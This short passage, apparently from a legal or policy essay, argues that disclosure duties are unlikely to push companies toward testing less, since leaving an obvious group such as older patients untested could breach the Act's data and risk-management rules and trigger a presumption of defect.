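Disclosure could also tempt companies to test less. If the company had never tested older patients separately, a lawyer would find no 82% figure in its file. But leaving out an obvious group would be a considerable risk, because it could breach the Act's rules on data and risk management, which would give the patient his presumption of defect. An expert could also run the missing test for the court, and the company would then have to explain why it hadn't.
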